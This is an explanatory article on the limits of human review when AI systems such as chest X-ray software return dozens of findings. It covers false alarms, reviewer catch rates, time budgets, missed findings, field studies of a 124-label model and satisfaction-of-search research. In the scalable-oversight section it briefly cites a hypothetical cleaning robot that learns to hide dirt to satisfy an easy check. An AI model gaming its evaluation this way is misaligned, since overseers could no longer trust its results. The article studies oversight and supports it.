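# Human oversight when an AI system returns dozens of findings at once

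## Many findings in one output: the arithmetic of checking them

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person reviews its output, and can reject or correct it, before anyone acts on it. This is simplest when the system gives one answer to one question, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Many systems now answer a single request with a long list. Software that reads chest X-rays reports every abnormality it detects, a prescribing system shows a doctor every risk in an order, and an AI code checker returns every flaw it detects in a program. Somebody then has to decide about each item. How well they can do this depends partly on their attention and partly on arithmetic that applies however attentive they are.

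A finding is a single claim, such as "rib fracture", that can be right or wrong on its own. Computer scientists call an output multi-label when it gives a separate result for each of many possible findings in the same case, any number of which can be present together. The reviewer is the person who must accept, reject or correct the findings.

Suppose an older patient has had a fall, and software checks the chest X-ray for ten findings. It reports four: a rib fracture, fluid around the lung, pneumonia and an enlarged heart. It does not report the other six: a lung nodule, a fractured vertebra, a collapsed lung, a hernia, scarring and a widened aorta. The patient's heart is actually normal in size, and the patient does have a nodule and a fractured vertebra. The software has therefore made three errors across the ten findings, although a single verdict of "abnormal" would have been correct.

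Three measures describe the quality of such a list, and each has more than one name. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, lists these names together. Sensitivity, also called the true positive rate, is the share of real problems that the system reports, here three out of five, or 60%. Computer scientists and lawyers call it recall. Specificity, or the true negative rate, is the share of absent problems that the system correctly leaves unreported, here four out of five, or 80%. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of reported findings that are right, here three out of four, or 75%. The wrong finding, the enlarged heart, is called a false alarm.

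Powers points out that recall and precision don't count the problems a system correctly leaves unreported. Specificity does, which makes it misleading for long lists. If the developer added a hundred rare conditions to the X-ray software, none of which this patient has, and the software correctly left them all blank, its specificity for this patient would rise from 80% to 99%, but the reviewer would still be reading the same four lines.

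Precision, for its part, depends on how common the condition is. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) gives the formula, in which prevalence is the share of cases that have the condition:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

When a label has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, 91% of its positive findings are correct if one patient in ten has the condition, 48% if one in a hundred does, and 8% if one in a thousand does. A long list of labels consists largely of rare conditions, so a system can be very accurate on each label and still send its reviewer many wrong findings.

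### How false alarms add up

Suppose a system has 124 labels, as one chest X-ray model does, and each label has a specificity of 99%. A healthy patient has none of the 124 conditions, so each label has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the average is 124 × 0.01, or 1.24 false alarms per healthy patient. If errors on different labels are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.99 to the power 124, or about 29%, so about 71% of healthy patients get at least one. Reducing that share to 5% would require a specificity of about 99.96% for each label.

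Sick patients get false alarms too. If a patient has three of the 124 conditions and the system is 90% sensitive, the list contains on average 2.7 right findings and 1.2 wrong ones, so about three findings in ten are wrong.

Doctors faced this problem well before AI. Laboratories commonly set the normal range of a blood test so that 95% of healthy people fall inside it (a specificity of 95%). Jørgensen and Lind (2022), in *Blood tests*, used this figure to calculate a healthy person's chance of at least one abnormal result from the bundles of tests that Danish general practitioners can order with a few clicks. The chance is close to 50% with 13 tests, up to 72% with a bundle of 25 tests for dementia, and up to 87% with a bundle of 40 for patients with vague symptoms. Each chance abnormality can lead to unnecessary tests, treatment or hospital stays.

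Jørgensen and Lind add that blood tests are not completely independent. The same is true of X-ray labels, since one blurred image can set off several at once. Correlation leaves the average at 1.24 false alarms per healthy patient but changes how they are spread over patients. If the 124 labels formed 31 groups of four, and the four labels in each group always erred together, the chance of at least one false alarm would drop from 71% to 27%, but every patient who got one would get at least four. If all 124 labels erred together, one healthy patient in a hundred would get 124 false alarms and the rest none. The 71% is therefore not a prediction for any real product, and the average is more reliable because it doesn't assume independence.

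A specificity of 99% is also optimistic. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, a July 2026 comparison on 500 X-rays, the software detected 96.9% of the abnormalities but had a specificity of 63.9% across all findings combined. Two radiologists had specificities of 93.2% and 95.5%, though they found fewer of the real abnormalities. False alarms also accumulate when a system looks for one kind of finding in many places. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, published in June 2026, reported 5.28 and 7.97 false alarms per scan for two commercial systems looking for lung nodules and masses, compared with 1.61 and 3.56 for two radiologists. Both radiologists also found a larger share of the real nodules than the systems did.

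### How errors get past a reviewer

The reviewer's job is to remove wrong findings. If a list has 40 findings, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, it contains two wrong findings on average. When a reviewer catches 80% of wrong findings, each finding has a 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, chance of being both wrong and uncaught. The chance that at least one wrong finding gets through is then 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If the reviewer catches only 30%, the chance per finding rises to 3.5%, and at least one error survives in about 76% of lists. In general, if a list has n findings, each wrong with probability p, and the reviewer catches a share c of the wrong ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ.

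The table gives the share of lists that still contain a wrong finding after review, when 5% of findings are wrong.

| Findings in the list | No review | Reviewer catches 30% | Reviewer catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| 40 | 87% | 76% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 97% | 63% |

To hold the figure for 40 findings down to 5%, a reviewer would have to catch about 97% of the wrong ones. (These figures again assume that errors fall independently. Bunched errors would leave more lists clean and make the others worse.)

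Planners tend to assume that reviewers have a high catch rate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation about the American food assistance programme, assumes that reviewers successfully correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags, and also tries 60% and 100%. An experiment by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, gives a much lower rate. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians dealt inadequately with the errors, which implies a catch rate of 25% to 35%. Between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited, and three quarters of the participants considered the drafts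 safe.

The experiment also offers a rough check on the formula. With four errors and a 30% catch rate, 99% of physicians should miss at least one error. Medical Economics reported that all but one of the 20 did, or 95%. The sample was small and the setting simulated, and editing a letter differs from ticking off findings, so 30% should not be treated as a general catch rate. But the experiment does show that qualified people who know the subject can have a catch rate far below 80%.

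Time is one likely reason for low rates. Forty findings at 15 seconds each take ten minutes. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the minutes each needs for a review of the required depth, and C is the minutes available. If each of the 40 findings needs two minutes, the list needs 80, and a reviewer who has ten must skip most findings or give all of them less time than they need. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis but cites evidence from patent offices that fits it. When a promotion cut the hours examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less valid.

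*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a model from the mathematics of search to relate review time to the errors caught. The chance of detecting an existing defect within time V is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to detect one. Lijo applies the model to a whole draft, but it works equally for a single finding. If κ is 42 seconds, a reviewer who spends 15 seconds on each finding catches 30% of the wrong ones. Catching 80% would take about 68 seconds per finding, or 45 minutes for the list. The two reviewers in the table could be the same person with different amounts of time available.

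How long a reviewer spends checking also depends on how much they trust the system. In Lijo's model, a worker who weighs the time spent checking against the consequences of a missed error stops checking once errors are rare enough. In one example, where a missed defect takes ten hours to fix, the worker stops when fewer than 0.85% of drafts are defective. Above that rate, a better AI system speeds up the work but just as many errors get through, because the worker checks less as the system improves. A worker who overrates the system works even faster but misses more errors. Lijo tested this last point with an AI model as the reviewer, so the result is not direct evidence about people. When the reviewer was given an error rate for the drafting system that was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine numbers in each brief and passed a wrong number in 22.5% of briefs, up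 from none.

Nobody sees the errors that reviewers miss, which also makes oversight difficult. In Naito's notation, if a share p of V outputs is wrong and reviewers detect a share d of the wrong outputs, then Vp(1 − d) errors escape, while the institution observes only Vpd. When reviewers have less time and d falls, the institution records fewer errors, so its records look better.

The catch rate may also change as the reviewer moves through the list, and studies of human error describe three ways this could happen. Alert fatigue means responding appropriately to alerts less often, which researchers attribute to the number of alerts or to their repetition. Satisfaction of search means missing or not reporting a further abnormality because the reviewer has already found one. Automation bias means giving an automated suggestion too much weight, by following a wrong one or by missing what it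 left out. Researchers disagree about the size and causes of all three.

### Wrong findings and missing findings

The errors discussed so far have all been on the list. The enlarged heart in the X-ray example is one of these, and the reviewer can catch it by looking at the heart in the image. The reviewer can't catch the missed nodule by reading the list, however carefully, because the four lines on the screen would look the same if the patient had no nodule. To find it, the reviewer has to go back to the X-ray and read it as though the software had reported nothing, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

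A developer could display all ten verdicts, including negative ones such as "no nodule". A missed finding would then appear as a wrong verdict that the reviewer can check, but the list would grow from four lines to ten, or to 124 with the larger system. A condition that has no label would still not appear.

Research on AI tools that look for mistakes in scientific papers shows the same asymmetry. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers reviewed all 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They couldn't measure sensitivity from that list because it didn't include the mistakes the checker had missed, so they planted 90 mistakes of their own, and the checker found 60% of them. If it is equally sensitive to natural mistakes, which nobody knows, it missed about 175 in addition to the 263 it found.

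Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, measured only the second quantity. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI reviewing systems and settings. The best caught 71 errors and returned 512 comments. The same model with extended reasoning switched off caught 66 and returned 704 comments. Nobody has checked how many of those comments were right, which would require an expert to judge each one. Together, the systems caught 93 errors. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted something from a paper, such as the statement that it reported all measures and exclusions. AI systems therefore also have trouble noticing what is missing, and a second system may not catch what the first one missed.

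In *For the record*, a review of the research, O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) report invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in clinical notes that AI drafted from recorded consultations, and omissions amounting to 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. They suggest that omissions may be particularly hard to identify, because the clinician has to notice what is missing instead of correcting what is there. The review also contains the best evidence cited here for human checking. In notes made by speech recognition, human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A plausible explanation is that a clinician who was in the room can compare the text with their memory of the conversation, whereas a reviewer who sees only a list of findings has no such memory to draw on.

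*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* simulates two versions of its programme. One reviews only the cases that the AI has flagged, and the other adds ordinary review of the remaining cases. When reviewers correct only 60% of flagged errors, the first version brings 17 jurisdictions to the study's target and the second brings 24. When they correct all flagged errors, the numbers are 21 and 27. Correcting every flagged error therefore brings fewer jurisdictions to the target (21) than correcting 60% of them and also reviewing the remaining cases (24).

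### What makes a check meaningful

A meaningful check is a review that would probably change the result if a finding were wrong or missing. A signature is no evidence of such a review, because a reviewer who studies each finding and one who signs every list without reading it both leave a signed form.

Acceptance rates hardly distinguish a reviewer who checks the findings from one who signs without reading. If two of 40 findings are wrong, the one who signs unread accepts all 40, and 95% of those acceptances are correct. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and never rejects a correct finding accepts 96% on average. The dependable way to tell them apart is to give them a known error, as in the experiment with the drafted replies, and see whether they catch it.

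By this definition, the 80% reviewer meaningfully checks each wrong finding, but the 30% reviewer does not. Neither meaningfully checks for missing findings unless they also examine the case itself. Meaningful checks of each finding can still leave a poor list, since a third of the 80% reviewer's 40-item lists still contain an error after review.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) set a different standard in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They hold that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, and propose that independent auditors question the responsible people about selected pieces of work, without AI help, and halt development of any piece that nobody can explain. Understanding surely helps a reviewer catch errors, but it cannot replace a test of whether the errors get caught, because someone who understands X-rays perfectly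 can still approve the thirty-fifth finding without properly checking it after ten minutes of reviewing.

### Too difficult or too plentiful

AI safety researchers discuss these problems as part of scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems whose output is too large or too difficult for people to judge unaided. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), where the original concern was the time and effort that evaluation takes. In their example, the best way to judge a cleaning robot would be to let the user examine the office for a few hours and see how happy they are with it, but nobody has hours to spend on every training example. The robot must learn from signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and may learn to hide the dirt. Amodei and colleagues asked how to make the best use of a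 limited "oversight budget", for example by combining a few thorough evaluations with many quick ones. They also noted that a system may take too many actions for human oversight to be practical, or take them too fast for people to judge.

Later work shifted the emphasis to difficulty. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In its experiments, people without specialist knowledge answered hard questions with the help of an unreliable chat assistant, and they did better than either the assistant alone or people working unaided. One of the two tasks, however, was hard only because participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The older concern also remains in *AI Alignment*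 (2023), a survey of the field that lists the high cost of frequent human evaluation as a practical challenge behind scalable oversight.

Buck Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argued that the more central case is when people could understand any single action of an AI system given enough time, but do not have time to examine them all. On this view, oversight depends on the budget per action. He conceded that the distinction between actions people lack the time to understand and actions they cannot understand disappears when an action is so subtle that examining it would use up a whole project's budget. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian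 government, lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the ways systems of several AI agents can fail.

In terms of the search formula, output is too difficult when κ, the time it takes to find an error, is so long that no practical amount of searching raises the catch rate much. It is too plentiful when κ is short but there are too many items to check each one properly. A radiologist can judge whether a rib is broken, so the problem with a long list of X-ray findings is normally quantity, and more reviewers or more time would help, though perhaps not for long. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays flat, doubling the capacity delays the overload by 2.6 years. Without more capacity, whoever sets the budget has to choose between a little time for every finding and enough time for some of them, such as a random sample.

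## A chest X-ray model that reports up to 124 findings

Annalise CXR, the chest X-ray model with 124 labels, is a commercial product that lists possible abnormalities for a radiologist to accept or reject. Annalise.ai, which began as a joint venture between the Australian technology company Harrison.ai and the radiology company I-MED, launched it in 2021. Harrison.ai now markets it under its own name. The company used the length of the list as a selling point. According to RAD Magazine's *Comprehensive chest x-ray AI launch is backed by positive study results*, it put the next most comprehensive product at 75 findings and most others at fewer than 15. *Machine Learning Augmented Interpretation of Chest X-rays*, a 2023 research review, found an average of 16.

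### From the image to the list

The developers trained the model on 821,681 images from 284,649 patients. Jones, Danaher and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of the effect of a comprehensive chest radiograph deep learning model*, explain that three radiologists from a pool of 120 independently labelled each image, so the model learned radiologists' judgement as its standard. The software uses neural networks to identify which findings are present and another to outline where they are. It receives only the X-ray, while the radiologist also has the referral, the patient's history and any earlier images. A correct finding can therefore be something the radiologist already knows, such as a collapsed lung that is already under treatment.

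The radiologist sees the findings in a window linked to the image, under two headings, "priority" and "other". The developers put 34 of the 124 findings in the priority group because of their clinical importance. Each case comes with a confidence indicator, and for some findings the software also marks the region on the X-ray and indicates the left or right side. In Jones and colleagues' field study, the list appeared only after the radiologist had read the image once.

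### In the laboratory and in practice

In *Effect of a comprehensive deep-learning model on the accuracy of chest x-ray* (2021), Seah, Tang and colleagues asked 20 radiologists to read 2,568 cases with and without the model, three months apart. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader rates a random X-ray with the finding as more suspicious than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. The radiologists averaged 0.713 alone and 0.808 with the model. With the model, their accuracy improved on 102 of the 127 findings in the study and fell on none. It was non-inferior on another 19, meaning that the statistics ruled out more than a small loss.

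The model alone scored 0.957, so the radiologists gained less than half of what they would have gained by copying it. They probably rejected or ignored many suggestions that were correct by the study's standard, although part of the gap may come from how people use rating scales. The cases were also "enriched", meaning disease was more common than in ordinary practice. That raises precision, so a radiologist who accepts the model's findings is right more often in such a study than in a clinic.

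In the field study by Jones and colleagues, 11 radiologists in an Australian network used the model in ordinary practice for nearly six weeks in late 2020. They used it on every eligible chest X-ray they reported, 2,972 cases in all. The model returned a median of five findings per case and a maximum of 20, and it returned none in 364 cases. The radiologists could reject a finding, mark it as one they had missed, or add one the model had not reported. They also answered three yes-or-no questions about whether the model had affected their report, the patient's treatment and further imaging.

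| What the radiologists recorded | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the whole list | 2,569 | 86.5% |
| Rejected one or more findings | 390 | 13% |
| Added a finding the model had missed | 13 | 0.5% |
| Significantly changed the report | 92 | 3.1% |
| Changed the patient's treatment | 43 | 1.4% |
| Recommended further imaging | 29 | 1.0% |

The radiologists rejected a single finding in most of the 390 cases and two or more in 84. They rejected 202 (5.3%) of the 3,796 priority findings the model displayed, including 15 of 54 rib fractures but only two of 292 partial lung collapses. The model also flagged two lung abnormalities that the radiologists had missed and that turned out to be cancer.

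The effect varied widely between radiologists. One reported significant changes in 22 of 186 cases, and another in three of 375. Three radiologists, all within four years of finishing their training, accounted for 57 of the 92 changed reports, though a statistical test found no reliable link with experience. These three may have missed more on their first reading, had a lower threshold for calling a change significant, or paid more attention to the list.

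### Why agreement does not show checking

Jones and colleagues could not have identified a radiologist who accepted every list without reading it, because nobody established afterwards which findings were present. They say they did not design the study to measure diagnostic accuracy.

Some of the radiologists' agreement with the model is hard to trust. They rejected something in only 13% of cases, far below the 71% calculated earlier for healthy patients. If errors on different labels were independent and the radiologists caught all of them, each label must have had a specificity of about 99.9%. The model may have been that good, but the radiologists may also have accepted false alarms or not bothered to reject trivial ones.

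In the Australian study, the radiologists accepted 649 findings of airspace opacity (patches where something other than air fills the lung, as in pneumonia) and did not add any that the model had missed. In a later comparison of four commercial tools by Plesner and colleagues, the best detected 91% of such disease. A model with that sensitivity would have missed about 64 in the Australian study. The tools and patients differed, so this is only a rough guide, but it is far from zero. The radiologists either overlooked these opacities too or saw them and did not record them, and the study would have counted both as agreement with the model.

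A rejection doesn't prove that the model was wrong, either. *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs* compared the same version of the software with radiologists' reports on 1,404 injured patients, checking both against CT scans. The radiologists were better at detecting fractures of the collarbone, upper arm and shoulder blade, and the software was better at detecting air around the lung and partial lung collapse. They did not differ significantly on rib fractures. Some of the 15 rib fractures that the Australian radiologists rejected may therefore have been real.

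The other figures depend on what the radiologists chose to report. They reported 92 significant changes but recorded missing only 20 priority findings, so most of the changes came from lower-priority findings or from misses they did not record. Jones and colleagues expected people to under-report their own mistakes, and concluded that the study probably underestimated the model's effect. That conclusion is plausible, and it favours the developer.

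Five of the nine authors worked for the developer, Annalise.ai, or were there on secondment, and a sixth was a consultant to it. The company supplied the software free and paid for a statistician. According to the paper, the study was conceived and designed independently of the company. Independent staff would have faced the same difficulty, however, because they too would have needed to know which findings were wrong. Researchers do know this in experiments where they plant wrong advice, which a later section describes.

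### What reading first protects

A radiologist who reads the X-ray before seeing the list has already searched the whole image. This protects against missing findings, and it gives the radiologist an opinion that the software has not influenced. (The first reading is itself open to satisfaction of search, the subject of the next section.)

The protection is weaker when the list contains a finding the radiologist did not see. Either the radiologist missed it or the software is wrong, and the first reading can't show which, so the radiologist has to look at the image again. In the field study, the radiologists rejected 202 priority findings and admitted missing 20, so they decided about ten out of eleven recorded disputes in their own favour. Without a reference standard, nobody can tell how many of those decisions were right.

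Reading the X-ray first also leaves little opportunity to save time, because the radiologist does the full reading and then checks the list as well. Seven of the ten radiologists who answered a survey after the study thought their reporting had become slightly slower. Jones and colleagues attribute this to the feedback that participants had to enter, which ordinary users would not have to do. A display setting also cannot ensure that the first reading stays thorough, because a radiologist who has seen hundreds of accurate lists has a reason to hurry, like the workers in Lijo's model.

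### More false alarms on complicated patients

Plesner and colleagues (2023) compared four AI tools, including a later version of Annalise, on X-rays of 2,040 Danish hospital patients. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Raises Doubt About AI Sensitivity for Smaller and Multiple Findings* gives the range of specificities across the tools for simple and complicated X-rays separately.

| Condition | Specificity, normal X-ray or one finding | Specificity, four or more findings |
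|---|---|---|
| Airspace disease | 85–96% | 27–69% |
| Air around the lung | 99–100% | 96–99% |
| Fluid around the lung | 95–100% | 65–92% |

At a specificity of 27%, a tool wrongly reports airspace disease in 73 of every 100 complicated patients who don't have it. False alarms are therefore most common on the X-rays with the most findings to check, but an overall specificity doesn't show this because it is averaged over many simple images. The radiologists' original reports gave false alarms for 11.6% of patients without airspace disease, compared with 13.7% to 36.9% for the tools. The comparison slightly favored the radiologists, who had side views, earlier images and clinical information that the software lacked.

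A false alarm may also be a real abnormality with the wrong name. Maiter and colleagues tested seven products, again including Annalise, on 5,235 X-rays from patients whom family doctors had referred to a hospital in Sheffield. HealthManagement's *Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection* reports that other diseases were the most common cause of false alarms for tumours, with a median share of 71%. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* describes the reverse error in two tools. One outlined a cancer correctly but labelled it a partial lung collapse, and the other labelled two nodules as an infection. A reviewer who checks only that something is visible where the software points can miss a wrong label, and a patient with an apparent infection may then get antibiotics instead of a CT scan.

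In breast screening, a standard measure can completely miss the burden of a long list of findings. Shahrvini, Wood and colleagues (2025) examined 3,183 screening exams by tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that shows the breast in thin layers. They counted an exam as a false positive if the woman had no breast cancer diagnosis within a year. AuntMinnie's *False-positive DBT findings differ between AI, radiologists* gives nearly identical rates, 9.7% for the AI and 9.5% for the radiologists. But the AI marked 932 findings that the radiologists did not, while the radiologists marked 315 that the AI did not. The AI therefore marked three or four such findings per false-positive exam, and the radiologists little more than one.

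Many of the AI's extra marks would be quick to dismiss, as 40% of them were benign calcium deposits. Even so, Hall (2025), in *What a DBT Screening Study Reveals About False Positives with AI*, quotes the researchers' view that AI in this form "may hinder rather than help screening performance". The study used one AI tool at one centre, on exams from 2013 to 2017, and did not measure how long it took to dismiss the marks. Its most useful result for a reviewer may be that the AI and the radiologists marked the same spot only 49 times. Of the 18 shared findings that led to a biopsy, 44% were high-risk lesions, so a finding that both marked independently seems to deserve more attention than one marked only by the AI.

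### Time saved and time spent

Such software seems to save time mainly when it finds nothing. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI reduced the average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. The whole saving came from images on which the AI reported no abnormality, where the time fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. When there were findings, radiologists took 18.6 seconds with AI and 18.4 without it. At that pace, a radiologist given five findings (the median in the Australian study) would have less than four seconds for each, even if they did nothing else. The time saved on empty lists is also a risk, because if the software misses a nodule and reports nothing, the radiologist spends 2.3 seconds less on the image that contains it.

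In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chest Radiography*, a 2026 study by Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, five radiologists read the X-rays of 1,200 consecutive patients five times, once unaided and once with each of four commercial AI tools. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* reports that three of the five became faster, by 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident. None of the tools consistently improved accuracy. For fluid around the lung and for nodules, several pairings of radiologist and tool were less accurate than the radiologist alone because false alarms increased.

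By contrast, the laboratory study of Annalise found improvement on 102 findings. The Munich study tested fewer conditions and different pairings of people and software, but it used consecutive patients instead of a set enriched with disease, which makes it a better guide to everyday work. The increase in confidence in Munich also deserves some suspicion, because it came without any general gain in accuracy. Plesner suggested in a release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023) that AI tools could raise radiologists' confidence by providing a second look.

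Radiologists' own accounts are more negative than the timings. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian report the opinions of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, using software that looks for bleeding in the brain. Only 10.8% said it had shortened their reading, while 33.8% said the time they spent on its false alarms outweighed its benefits. A third felt legally vulnerable when they overrode it. One wrote, "Please remove AI completely", though another called the tool great. This software looks for only one kind of finding, so false alarms can be a burden even when the list of findings is short.

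In the same survey, half of the radiologists trusted the software when it agreed with them, but only 3.1% did when it disagreed, so a second opinion from the software may not correct their mistakes. A reviewer who believes the software only when it agrees will easily reject false alarms, but will also reject correct findings that they missed. Radiologists may accept the software's disagreement more often in practice than the survey suggests, since the Munich radiologists evidently accepted some wrong findings.

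Some newer systems save time by writing the report. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, AIRead, which locates abnormal regions, sorts them into 61 categories of finding, and passes the result to a language model that writes the text. In one study from the systematic review, AI-drafted reports reduced reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and raised sensitivity for several findings, including a widened outline of the centre of the chest (from 84.3% to 90.8%). The corresponding author worked for the developer.

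A false alarm also stays in a drafted report unless the radiologist deletes it. The radiologists in the Australian study wrote their own reports, so a false alarm appeared only if they added it. A draft also has to state which findings are absent, and the radiologist must check each of these statements, such as "no fracture". The physicians in the previous section who let errors through in AI-drafted letters were in the same position. A radiologist could still read the image before opening the draft, but would lose much of the time the draft saves.

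### The case for a long list

Developers argue that people miss a great deal and cannot know in advance what they will miss. Jones and colleagues cite error rates of 20% to 50% for chest X-rays that show disease. In *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities* (2024), Anderson, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues, most of them from the developer Imagen Technologies, cite misses in about 30% of abnormal exams. Annalise.ai's chief executive, Dimitry Tran, called the product "another set of eyes" at its launch. The chief medical officer of Qure.ai, a competitor, told Imaging Technology News (2026) that such software would "substantially reduce missed diagnoses".

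Independent evidence supports part of this. In the Sheffield comparison, the radiologists' reports identified 59.7% of the cancers visible on the X-rays, and three of the seven products detected more. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 93,326 X-rays at five English hospital trusts. Of the 558 lung cancers later diagnosed, 53 were in patients whose X-ray the AI had flagged but the radiologist had reported as normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had reported an abnormality. Some of the 53 flags may have been for something other than the cancer, because the comparison counted any abnormality.

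The field study also offers some support for software that looks for many kinds of finding. The 20 priority findings that its radiologists admitted to missing were of 11 kinds. Five were rib fractures, five were single lung nodules, and the rest included a misplaced catheter and air under the skin. Software that looked only for nodules would have caught a quarter of them.

Someone has to look at many findings for each useful one. The Australian radiologists received about 15,000 findings and significantly changed 92 reports, or one for every 165 findings. Presumably they had already seen most of these findings and could confirm them at a glance. In the English trial, the AI and the radiologist's report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays (30.3%). Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and found nothing to act on in 21,511 (81%). The paper's headline figure of 6,750 X-rays with actionable findings appears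 to include the 1,756 that nobody reviewed. An expert would therefore have to examine about five disagreements to find one that mattered, and a busy department may not have the staff to do this. Woznitza and colleagues also raise the "cry wolf" problem, in which repeated false alarms lead readers to stop trusting the software.

Regulatory approval gives hospitals little help in choosing between products. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) reports that all seven products in the Sheffield comparison had the CE mark required for sale in Europe, and one, qXR, also had clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. But their precision for tumours ranged from 1.5% to 28.4%, and the number of false alarms they added compared with the radiologists' reports ranged from 10 to 2,039.

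Hospitals can, however, decide how much of the list to use. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), including a co-author from Annalise.ai, did this for seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. They wanted the software to move suspicious X-rays up the reporting queue, which European and British regulators treat as a separate use from showing findings to a radiologist. They ran Annalise in the background on 13,802 X-rays and calculated the effect of letting 18, 32 or 41 of its 124 findings trigger priority. The precision figures assume 1% of patients have a detectable cancer.

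| Findings that trigger priority | Known cancers flagged | All X-rays flagged | Precision for lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% | 8.4% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% | 4.4% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% | 2.6% |

On these estimates, going from 18 findings to 32 would flag about seven more cancers among the 13,802 patients, with roughly 210 false alarms for each. Going from 32 to 41 would flag about two more, with over 1,100 false alarms for each. The trusts chose 32. Their test set contained only cancers whose X-ray report had already mentioned an abnormality, so the table can't show how many overlooked cancers a longer list would catch. A false alarm also matters less in a queue than on a radiologist's screen, because somebody reads the X-ray anyway. But the benefit may also be small. In the English trial, moving flagged X-rays up the queue shortened the median wait for a report from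 47 hours to 34, but the median time to a CT scan remained 53 days.

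## Experiments on missing a second abnormality after finding the first

The term "satisfaction of search" goes back to the 1960s, when W. J. Tuddenham and M. J. Smith suggested that a reader who finds one abnormality feels that it explains the image, stops looking and misses others. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021), a review of the research, cites an estimate that such misses account for up to a third of certain reading errors. Psychologists have found the same effect in students looking for the letter T among Ls. They call it "subsequent search misses", a name that doesn't assume a cause.

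If finding one abnormality makes people miss another, starting with an AI's list of correct findings could make a reviewer less likely to notice abnormalities the AI missed.

### The same X-ray with and without a nodule

It is hard to tell from hospital records whether the effect is real, because an image with two abnormalities may also be more cluttered than an image with one. In 1990 Kevin Berbaum of the University of Iowa and his colleagues introduced a design that avoids this problem. They took chest X-rays with real ("native") abnormalities and made a second version of each by adding a simulated lung nodule. Radiologists read both versions. The two versions differ only in the nodule, so the nodule is responsible if radiologists are worse at detecting the native abnormalities when it is present.

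These experiments measure accuracy by the AUC, as the study of the 124-finding model did. They also measure the reader's threshold, which is how suspicious something must look before the reader reports it. A reader whose threshold rises will miss more real abnormalities and raise fewer false alarms, but the AUC stays the same if the reader is still as good at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

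Every explanation of the effect depends on the reader having found the nodule first, but the design includes no check that this happened. Adamo and colleagues point out that a nodule's mere presence might interfere, even if the reader hasn't noticed it yet.

Psychologists do record the order, but this creates a bias. People usually find the easier target first, so the remaining targets are harder than average, and comparing them with all single targets exaggerates the effect. Adamo and colleagues report the results of four calculation methods on one dataset. The effect size, relative to the variation between people, ranged from 0.93 to 1.63, and the method that best corrects the bias gave 0.95. The effect is therefore real in these displays, but some published figures are too large.

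### Do people stop looking too early?

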